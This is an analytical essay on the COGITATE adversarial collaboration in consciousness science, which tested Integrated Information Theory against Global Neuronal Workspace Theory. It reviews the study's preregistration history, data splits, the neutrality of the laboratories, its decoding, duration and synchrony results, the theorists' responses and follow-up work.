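Results from different sites can be compared only if the sites run the same experiment. Yale and Donders used the same model of scanner, and Birmingham and Peking used the same MEG system. Each site followed written operating procedures, with variations for its own equipment. *A standardized framework to test event-based experiments* (Lepauvre, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2024) describes how to test a laboratory's set-up before any participant arrives. Among other things, the teams checked that pictures appeared for the right length of time and that the markers in the brain recording matched what was on the screen.

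Some differences remained, such as the distance from the participant to the screen, which was about 113 centimetres at Yale and 134 at Donders. Khalaf and colleagues compared the two groups' behaviour and found that the data favoured "no difference" by a factor of about five for accuracy in spotting targets and about three for reaction times. This is moderate evidence that the sites were equivalent for the task, though it isn't a direct comparison of brain activity.

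As a further safeguard, the consortium decided whose data to keep without looking at anything that bore on the theories. Healthy volunteers had to spot at least 80% of the targets and raise false alarms no more than 20% of the time. For patients the limits were 70% and 30%. The monitoring team also checked eye movements and noise in the recordings. A participant could therefore be excluded for falling asleep or fidgeting, but not for showing little activity in the PFC. The consortium kept three patients who fell slightly short of the limits because replacements were hard to find, and ARC-COGITATE reports this as a deviation from the plan.

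The consortium's most important safeguard was to divide the data. Brain recordings can be analyzed in many defensible ways, and a researcher who tries several and reports the best can find support for almost anything. For decoding alone, Melloni and colleagues listed seven types of classifier they might use. To guard against this, the teams tried their methods on one part of the fMRI and MEG data, the optimization set. They then wrote the chosen methods into the preregistration and applied them to the remaining people, whose data they had not yet examined. In MEG, for instance, they used the optimization set to identify the posterior areas that responded strongly to the pictures, then decoded only from those areas in the remaining data. ARC-COGITATE compared the results from the two parts and found them largely compatible.

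The iEEG data were not divided this way. ARC-COGITATE explains that the patients were too few and the electrode positions too varied, and that the pandemic had made recruitment harder still. The decision is understandable, since a group of half the 32 patients might have had no electrodes at all in some areas. But iEEG is also the method best suited to testing the predictions about timing, and it had the smallest sample and lacked the strongest protection against choosing a convenient analysis.

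### Four versions of the plan

The consortium filed its plans on the Open Science Framework, a public website that stamps each document with a date. Researchers can embargo a document, which hides its contents for a time without changing the date. Readers can reconstruct the sequence of events from the protocol and a history of the project that ARC-COGITATE published.

- **Version 1, January 2019.** The consortium filed it under embargo before the main grant began. Melloni, Mudrik and Pitts amended the plan after pilot studies later that year, and again after trial runs in the six laboratories.
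- **Version 3.0, public around May 2021.** By then data collection had been under way since 2020. According to Melloni and colleagues, however, they had frozen the original and amended files before it began.
- **Version 4.0, December 2022.** It added the detailed analysis methods and stayed under embargo until about June 2023, when the consortium presented its final results in New York.

The consortium later filed separate preregistrations for the fMRI and MEG parts of Experiment 2.

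COGITATE notes in its list of publications that the team wrote version 4.0 after developing the analyses on the first third of the data from Experiment 1. The team had also presented early results at a conference in Amsterdam in July 2022. A prediction therefore has to appear in version 3.0 or earlier to count as made without knowledge of the data. Version 4.0 can only show that the team fixed its methods before testing them on the remaining two thirds.

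The split changed from halves to thirds somewhere between these versions. In the protocol, Melloni and colleagues planned to use half the data for optimization and half for replication. ARC-COGITATE gives the new proportions in the 2025 paper without explaining why they changed. The change strengthened the test but left less data for choosing methods. An even split of the 97 usable MEG recordings would have left about 48 people for the test and 92% power for a medium effect, instead of 65 people and 98%. The change would be suspicious if the team had examined more than a third of the data and then moved some of it back into the test, but nothing in the published record suggests that.

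The COVID-19 pandemic closed laboratories soon after recording began in 2020. The team had planned to finish collecting data before working on the analysis, but the delays made the two stages overlap. This overlap does not undermine the plan as long as nobody analyses the test set early. The teams completed the fMRI and MEG recordings for Experiment 1 first, while iEEG recording, which depends on who needs surgery, continued.

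### What the protocol paper can prove

PLOS ONE received the protocol paper by Melloni and colleagues on 16 November 2021, accepted it on 3 May 2022 and published it on 10 February 2023, according to its first page. ARC-COGITATE calls it a "Registered Report", which usually means that a journal reviews a plan before the researchers collect their data and promises to publish the results however they turn out. PLOS ONE labels the paper a "Study Protocol", which carries no such promise, and the results appeared in a different journal.

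The timing also limited what the review could achieve, because data collection was about half finished when Melloni and colleagues submitted the paper. The team could have corrected a serious flaw in the pictures or the task only by discarding the recordings it already had. Reviewers could still influence the predictions and the analysis, but the paper deliberately leaves many details of the analysis open. When the paper appeared, two months after version 4.0, it was already out of date because it still described the even split.

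The paper is nonetheless good evidence that Dehaene, Tononi and Koch put their names to a specific set of opposed predictions, which is what matters most for an adversarial collaboration. The journal accepted the text two months before the team presented early results in Amsterdam. Only the earlier preregistrations can prove that the predictions came before the data.

### How neutral the laboratories were

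In the 2025 paper, ARC-COGITATE writes that "theory-neutral teams" conducted all the research and that it kept the theories' proponents apart from data collection and analysis. The Wisconsin laboratory does not fit this description, because Boly ran the recordings there. COGITATE's website also lists Tononi first under that laboratory and labels him "Adversary".

The Wisconsin group recorded from patients, and two of its members, Urszula Gorska-Klimowska and Csaba Kozma, also helped to check data quality across all three methods. Gorska-Klimowska divided the participants between the optimization and test sets. Melloni and colleagues had written in the protocol that the monitoring team would not belong to the laboratories collecting the data.

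Only IIT had a proponent in charge of a recording site, but GNWT's side had some access too. COGITATE's website lists Dehaene on the "Data Monitoring Team". Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos, like Boly, advised on methods. He belonged to the same research unit as Dehaene when the protocol came out, and he later took part on the adversaries' side in discussions of the draft paper.

In the protocol, Melloni and colleagues assign the collection and analysis of the data to researchers "without prior commitment to either theory", which is hard to reconcile with its inclusion of the theory leaders on the analysis team. Perhaps the theorists were meant to advise while others did the work. ARC-COGITATE did consult both sides about which brain areas to analyse, and other people ran the main analyses. But this is an inference, because the consortium does not explain how Boly's several roles fit with the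 separation described in the paper.

"Neutral" is therefore a fair description of the people who ran the decisive analyses, but it is too strong for the project as a whole. The practical risk of bias seems small. Surgeons chose where the electrodes went and a computer showed the pictures, so it is hard to see how anyone at Wisconsin could have biased a recording towards IIT. Decisions about which noisy electrodes to discard leave slightly more room for bias. The released data should let outsiders check for this by repeating the iEEG analyses without the Wisconsin patients.

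### Opening the data to everyone

The consortium accepted only participants who agreed to the public release of their data. It has since released the recordings and analysis code from Experiment 1 under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. *Open multi-center intracranial electroencephalography dataset with task probing conscious visual perception* (Seedat, Lepauvre and colleagues, 2025) described the iEEG data in May 2025. Papers by Khalaf and colleagues on the fMRI data and by Liu and colleagues on the MEG data followed in May 2026.

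The released samples are larger than those in the 2025 analysis. In its guide to the data, the COGITATE Consortium counts 118 people for fMRI, 100 for MEG and 38 for iEEG. Khalaf and colleagues left out only two of the 120 people scanned with fMRI, whereas ARC-COGITATE excluded twelve from its analysis. The iEEG figure is harder to explain because it exceeds the 34 patients ARC-COGITATE reports recruiting, and the guide contains no explanation. Anyone reproducing the published results will first have to select the same participants.

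The release also includes recordings that ARC-COGITATE left out of the 2025 paper. They come from a cap of 64 electrodes that measured the electrical activity of participants' brains during MEG. Khalaf and colleagues hope that other researchers will use the data to test some of the many theories of consciousness that were not part of the contest. These data all come from Experiment 1. The consortium was still analysing Experiment 2 when the *Nature* paper appeared, and its guide describes that part of the release as "in preparation".

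## Judging the theories by the agreed rules

In the protocol, Melloni and colleagues colour-coded the possible outcomes of each test. Green outcomes support a theory and red ones count against it. Yellow outcomes are negative but less conclusive, because the method or analysis might have missed a real effect. The combination of outcomes determines whether a theory gets a pass, a fail or only a challenge.

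ARC-COGITATE also gave more weight to predictions central to a theory and to methods well suited to testing them. The main requirements for Experiment 1 were as follows.

| Prediction | What GNWT needed | What IIT needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Critical: category and orientation both decodable from the PFC | Not critical: both decodable from posterior cortex, with no gain from adding the PFC |
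| Duration | Critical: a burst in the PFC when a picture appears and another when it vanishes | Critical: posterior activity and content that last as long as the picture |
| Synchrony | Critical: a brief link between category-selective areas and the PFC, 0.3–0.5 s after the picture appears | Critical: a lasting link between category-selective areas and V1/V2 |

These rules were lenient about how broadly a result had to hold. Category decoding had to work for only one pair of categories, such as faces and objects, orientation decoding for only one category, and the duration prediction for only one feature of the picture. Failed decoding would also have counted less against IIT than against GNWT, because the consortium treated decoding as non-critical for IIT. IIT is about the information a system holds from its own point of view, which may differ from what an outside observer can decode.

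### Decoding: category without orientation

A classifier could distinguish faces from objects using activity from either region, even when the researchers trained it on data from one task and tested it on data from the other. It was much less accurate when it used PFC activity to identify which way a face was looking. ARC-COGITATE reports these approximate accuracies.

| Distinction | Region | iEEG | MEG | fMRI |
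|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object (chance 50%) | Posterior cortex | Over 95% | Above chance | 75% |
| Face or object (chance 50%) | PFC | 70% | Above chance | 60% |
| Face seen from left, right or front (chance 33%) | Posterior cortex | 95% | 75% | 45% |
| Face seen from left, right or front (chance 33%) | PFC | Not above chance | 35% | Not above chance |

The 35% from MEG is barely better than guessing, and ARC-COGITATE warns that the signal may have leaked from posterior areas. The iEEG data favour a real absence, with Bayes factors between 5 and 9, which means the data are five to nine times as probable if there is no orientation signal as if there is one. With fMRI, between 34% and 55% of the small cubes of prefrontal tissue favoured absence, at most 9% favoured presence, and the rest were inconclusive.

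Whether GNWT passed depends on which version of the rule one applies. ARC-COGITATE introduces the test by requiring evidence for both category and orientation to pass, but its discussion treats evidence for either as enough to avoid failure. GNWT avoids failure under the second version, but its pass under the first depends on the doubtful MEG result. The consortium counts the missing orientation information, and the complete absence of information about *which* face or object a person saw, as a key challenge to the theory.

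GNWT's supporters can reasonably reply that each electrode sums the activity of a great many neurons, so it could miss a fine distinction if cells that prefer left-facing and right-facing heads lie side by side. The electrodes detected category clearly, but category is a coarser distinction than orientation.

Another test could count against IIT but not GNWT. IIT predicted that adding the PFC to posterior cortex would not make decoding more accurate, whereas GNWT allows either result because the workspace broadcasts information without adding any. Accuracy did not improve. The Bayes factors against an improvement were very large for iEEG (about 19,000 for faces and objects) and modest for MEG (about 3). But the iEEG classifier was already over 95% correct with posterior data alone, which left little room for improvement, so the MEG result may be the fairer test even though its evidence is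 weaker.

### Duration: 25 electrodes against none

ARC-COGITATE tested the predictions about time mainly with high-gamma activity, fast fluctuations that rise and fall with the firing of nearby neurons. Of 657 posterior electrodes in 31 patients, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was on the screen. Twelve of these, mostly in early visual areas, did so for every kind of picture. The other 13, mostly in the lower temporal lobe, did so for particular categories, usually faces.

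Less than 4% of the posterior electrodes showed sustained activity. This satisfied IIT's rule, which required sustained activity but set no minimum amount. Even among the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only eight stayed active while the face remained visible. Most of the others responded briefly when it appeared.

In the PFC, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found such pairs at ten electrodes in visual cortex, so it could detect them. A looser, exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts. Both came about 0.15 seconds after the change on the screen, well before the predicted 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

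The consortium also examined whether the content of the activity lasted, by comparing how similar the patterns were for different pictures at each moment. Posterior activity differed between faces and objects throughout a picture shown for 1.5 seconds, and it also differed from one object to another. Information about the orientation of faces was weak and faded after half a second, contrary to IIT's prediction. In the PFC, the difference between faces and objects appeared at the start of the picture and did not return at the end.

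MEG supported neither theory on these points, so the result depends on iEEG, the only method for which the consortium had not set aside test data. ARC-COGITATE notes that two independent studies with comparable methods reached similar results. This makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky choice of analysis.

GNWT's failure here is serious but not clear-cut, because the protocol qualified its prediction of the second burst with "possibly also". ARC-COGITATE responds that when a blank screen replaces a face, the person's experience obviously changes, so the workspace should have registered the change somehow.

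Pitts and Fallon have since questioned an assumption behind the whole test. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), they blame the field's lack of progress on the belief that waking life is a continuous "stream" of conscious representations. If experience is patchier, a person may not be conscious of a face for every moment of the 1.5 seconds. Activity that tracks the picture might then not track the experience, and IIT's success on this prediction would be weaker evidence for the theory.

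### Synchrony: a failed measure and a second one

For synchrony, the consortium had registered a measure called pairwise phase consistency. In each trial, the rhythms in two brain regions differ in phase by some angle θ. The measure compares this angle across every pair of trials, *j* and *k*, and averages the results:

PPC = average of cos(θ*j* − θ*k*)

PPC equals 1 if the two regions keep the same phase difference in every trial, and is close to 0 if the difference is random.

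Neither theory's prediction was confirmed on this measure. With iEEG, face- and object-selective areas synchronised with V1/V2, but for less than 0.75 seconds and only at 2 to 25 Hz. IIT had predicted lasting synchrony in the faster gamma range. Most of the effect also came from both regions reacting to the same picture at the same time, which doesn't require communication between them. No category-specific link to the PFC appeared in the window GNWT had predicted. The Bayes factors for these absences ranged from 1.15, which is almost no evidence, to 5.32.

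ARC-COGITATE then measured whether the *strength* of activity in two regions rises and falls together. The iEEG data now showed brief links between the PFC and both face- and object-selective areas, in the gamma range and at the time GNWT had predicted. Links to V1/V2 appeared for objects but were also brief, so the lasting connection IIT predicted was still missing. The fMRI data linked the fusiform face area to both early visual cortex and part of the PFC, but showed no such links for the object area.

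This is encouraging for GNWT, but the consortium turned to the second measure after the registered one had shown no effect, and it calls the iEEG results exploratory. The paper's abstract lists synchrony between frontal and early visual areas among the main findings without describing it as exploratory. The failure of IIT's prediction is less conclusive because few electrodes covered V1 and V2.

### Which theory did better

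ARC-COGITATE considers the lack of lasting posterior synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, and the missing burst of activity when a picture disappears the most substantial challenge to GNWT. It names no winner and leaves readers to weigh the evidence. By the agreed rules, though, IIT did somewhat better. It passed one of its two critical tests, while GNWT failed the duration test, got no support from the registered measure of synchrony, and its pass on decoding was doubtful at best.

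This advantage means less than it appears to, because rival theories share other predictions besides those about location. ARC-COGITATE points out that some of them may also predict sustained posterior activity, whereas the prediction about synchrony is more distinctive of IIT. GNWT's most distinctive predictions concern timing and connections. Each theory therefore did worst on its more distinctive predictions, and its best result was on a prediction it shares with rivals.

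### What the theorists conceded

In 2019, each side had promised to admit error if the results went against it. IIT's proponents came closer to doing so than Dehaene did. In their reply, published with the *Nature* paper, they acknowledge that the results did not confirm lasting synchrony in the gamma range and that they may have predicted the wrong frequencies, but they do not accept that this counts against the theory itself. Their other explanations are that there were too few electrodes in V1/V2, and that tiny eye movements after the first half-second may have shifted the image onto different neurons.

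They also object that the iEEG team relaxed a requirement in the registered plan to include only electrodes that were active in all three time windows. The objection is fair procedurally, but relaxing the requirement probably isn't why the prediction failed, because ARC-COGITATE reports similar results from an analysis restricted to active electrodes.

IIT's proponents claimed success on the rest. They concluded that posterior areas are sufficient for consciousness and that neither the PFC nor global broadcasting is necessary. The experiment cannot show this, because the PFC was working normally in every participant and responded to the pictures, so nobody observed what posterior cortex does without it. The proponents also cite the decoding result as support, although a bad result there would have counted little against IIT.

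GNWT's supporters conceded less. When three judges gave IIT more points for the first results in 2023, Dehaene replied that this round of experiments had limitations and that the tests still to come would support the role of the prefrontal cortex. A later reply from GNWT's supporters, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, stresses that several analyses confirmed key predictions, including a brief ignition after a picture appears. It gives the predicted window as 200 to 800 milliseconds, which is much easier to meet than the registered window of 300 to 500 milliseconds.

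An essay in Nautilus explains this reluctance with the Duhem–Quine thesis, the idea that no experiment tests a theory in isolation. A prediction always depends on other assumptions, for instance about electrodes or frequencies, and a theorist can give up one of those instead of the theory. Koch made the one clear public concession of 2023, on a separate matter, when he gave David Chalmers a case of wine for winning their 1998 bet. Koch had bet that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years.

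### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They were responding to news coverage of the Cogitate results, some of which presented IIT as a leading theory that had just done well in a test. The signatories included Hakwan Lau, who had attended the founding workshop. They praised the experimenters' skill but argued that the predictions came from particular theorists and did not follow from IIT's core ideas, so the experiments had not meaningfully tested the theory.

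This objection is strong against the claim about the back of the brain, which IIT's proponents had labelled auxiliary, but weaker against the prediction about duration, which follows much more directly from the theory. GNWT's core also went untested, so the objection is a better reason for declaring no winner than for singling out IIT.

The critics published a revised version in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, arguing that IIT's central claims are untestable. Tononi and his collaborators replied in the same journal that the dispute was a clash of two paradigms, one starting from what the brain computes and the other from experience. That describes the disagreement well, but a theory has to make testable predictions wherever it starts. The failed synchrony prediction counts in IIT's favour on testability, because it shows that the theory's proponents had made a prediction that could fail.

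### Twenty-two months to publication

The plan in 2019 was for a journal to commit to publishing the results before anyone knew them, but this didn't happen. Such a commitment would have prevented editors and reviewers from favouring a clear winner or rejecting an inconclusive result. The consortium posted its preprint, *An adversarial collaboration to critically evaluate theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2023), in June 2023 and submitted the paper to *Nature* at the same time. According to ARC-COGITATE, the journal accepted it in early 2025 after several rounds of revision. *Nature* published it on 30 April, 22 months after submission.

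The reviewers therefore knew the results when they judged the methods, and the consortium revised its paper during a public argument over one of the theories. The preregistration and the preprint limited how much the consortium could change its account, since anyone can compare them with the final version. *Nature* has also released the reviews. Readers can use these records to look for bias, but a commitment in advance would have removed one source of it.

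### Experiment 2 so far

Some results from the video game appeared in a conference poster in May, *Two stages of processing for visual awareness* (Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues, 2026). The poster compared the brain's electrical responses to faces and objects that players reported seeing with responses to those they reported missing. The responses differed twice before the game stopped to question the player, first at about 220 to 270 milliseconds and then at about 320 to 550 milliseconds. The later difference appeared over both the front and the back of the head.

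A later wave called the P3b, which GNWT's supporters have long treated as a sign of ignition, appeared only at 800 to 1,000 milliseconds. By then the game had prompted the players to report what they had seen.

Pitts and colleagues trained a classifier on the trials with answers and used it to label the trials without a question as seen or unseen. The two earlier differences appeared again but the P3b did not, which suggests that the P3b is tied to reporting rather than seeing. The reappearance of the earlier signals is weaker evidence that they are tied to seeing, because a classifier that relies on a signal to sort trials will produce groups that differ in that signal, whether or not it sorts them correctly.

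The second difference falls close to the time window GNWT predicted for ignition, which gives Dehaene some reason for his optimism. But the difference's position on the scalp doesn't show that it arose in the PFC, and the poster covers neither the decoding of content nor the activity before a picture appears. As of December 2026, the consortium does not seem to have published a full comparison of Experiment 2's results with the registered predictions.

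### Two changes of method in 2026

Two protocols published in 2026 address different weaknesses of the Cogitate design. One tests IIT against GNWT in monkeys and mice, because researchers can intervene in these animals' brains as well as record from them. Recordings can show that the PFC is active when someone sees a face, but not whether the person would still see it if the PFC were inactive. IIT's proponents predict that the person would still see the face, perhaps without some abstract aspect of the experience, whereas GNWT implies that conscious perception would be impaired.

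An intervention tests these claims against each other much more directly than asking where a classifier works best. It also brings back the old problem of having to infer an animal's experience from its behaviour, because silencing the PFC may disrupt the behaviour while leaving the experience intact.

The other protocol replaces pass and fail with Bayesian model comparison. Researchers turn each theory into a statistical model that assigns probabilities to the possible results, and then calculate how probable the actual data are under each:

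odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under theory A ÷ probability of the data under theory B)

The fraction in brackets is a Bayes factor. ARC-COGITATE also used Bayes factors, but mostly to judge whether a single effect was present. Using them to compare whole theories allows evidence to accumulate. If two independent results favour theory A by factors of 3 and 5, together they favour it by a factor of 15. In its 2025 paper, ARC-COGITATE had called for a formal method of combining evidence because it had found no agreed way to weigh a success in one test against a failure in another.

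The method also limits how much a theory can gain from a hedged prediction. Suppose GNWT's proponents had given a second burst in the PFC a probability of 95%. Its absence would then have counted heavily against the theory. Had they given it 50%, in keeping with "possibly also", its absence would have counted far less against the theory, but its presence would also have counted less in its favor. Theorists would have to choose these probabilities before seeing the data, and two proponents of the same theory might choose quite different ones.
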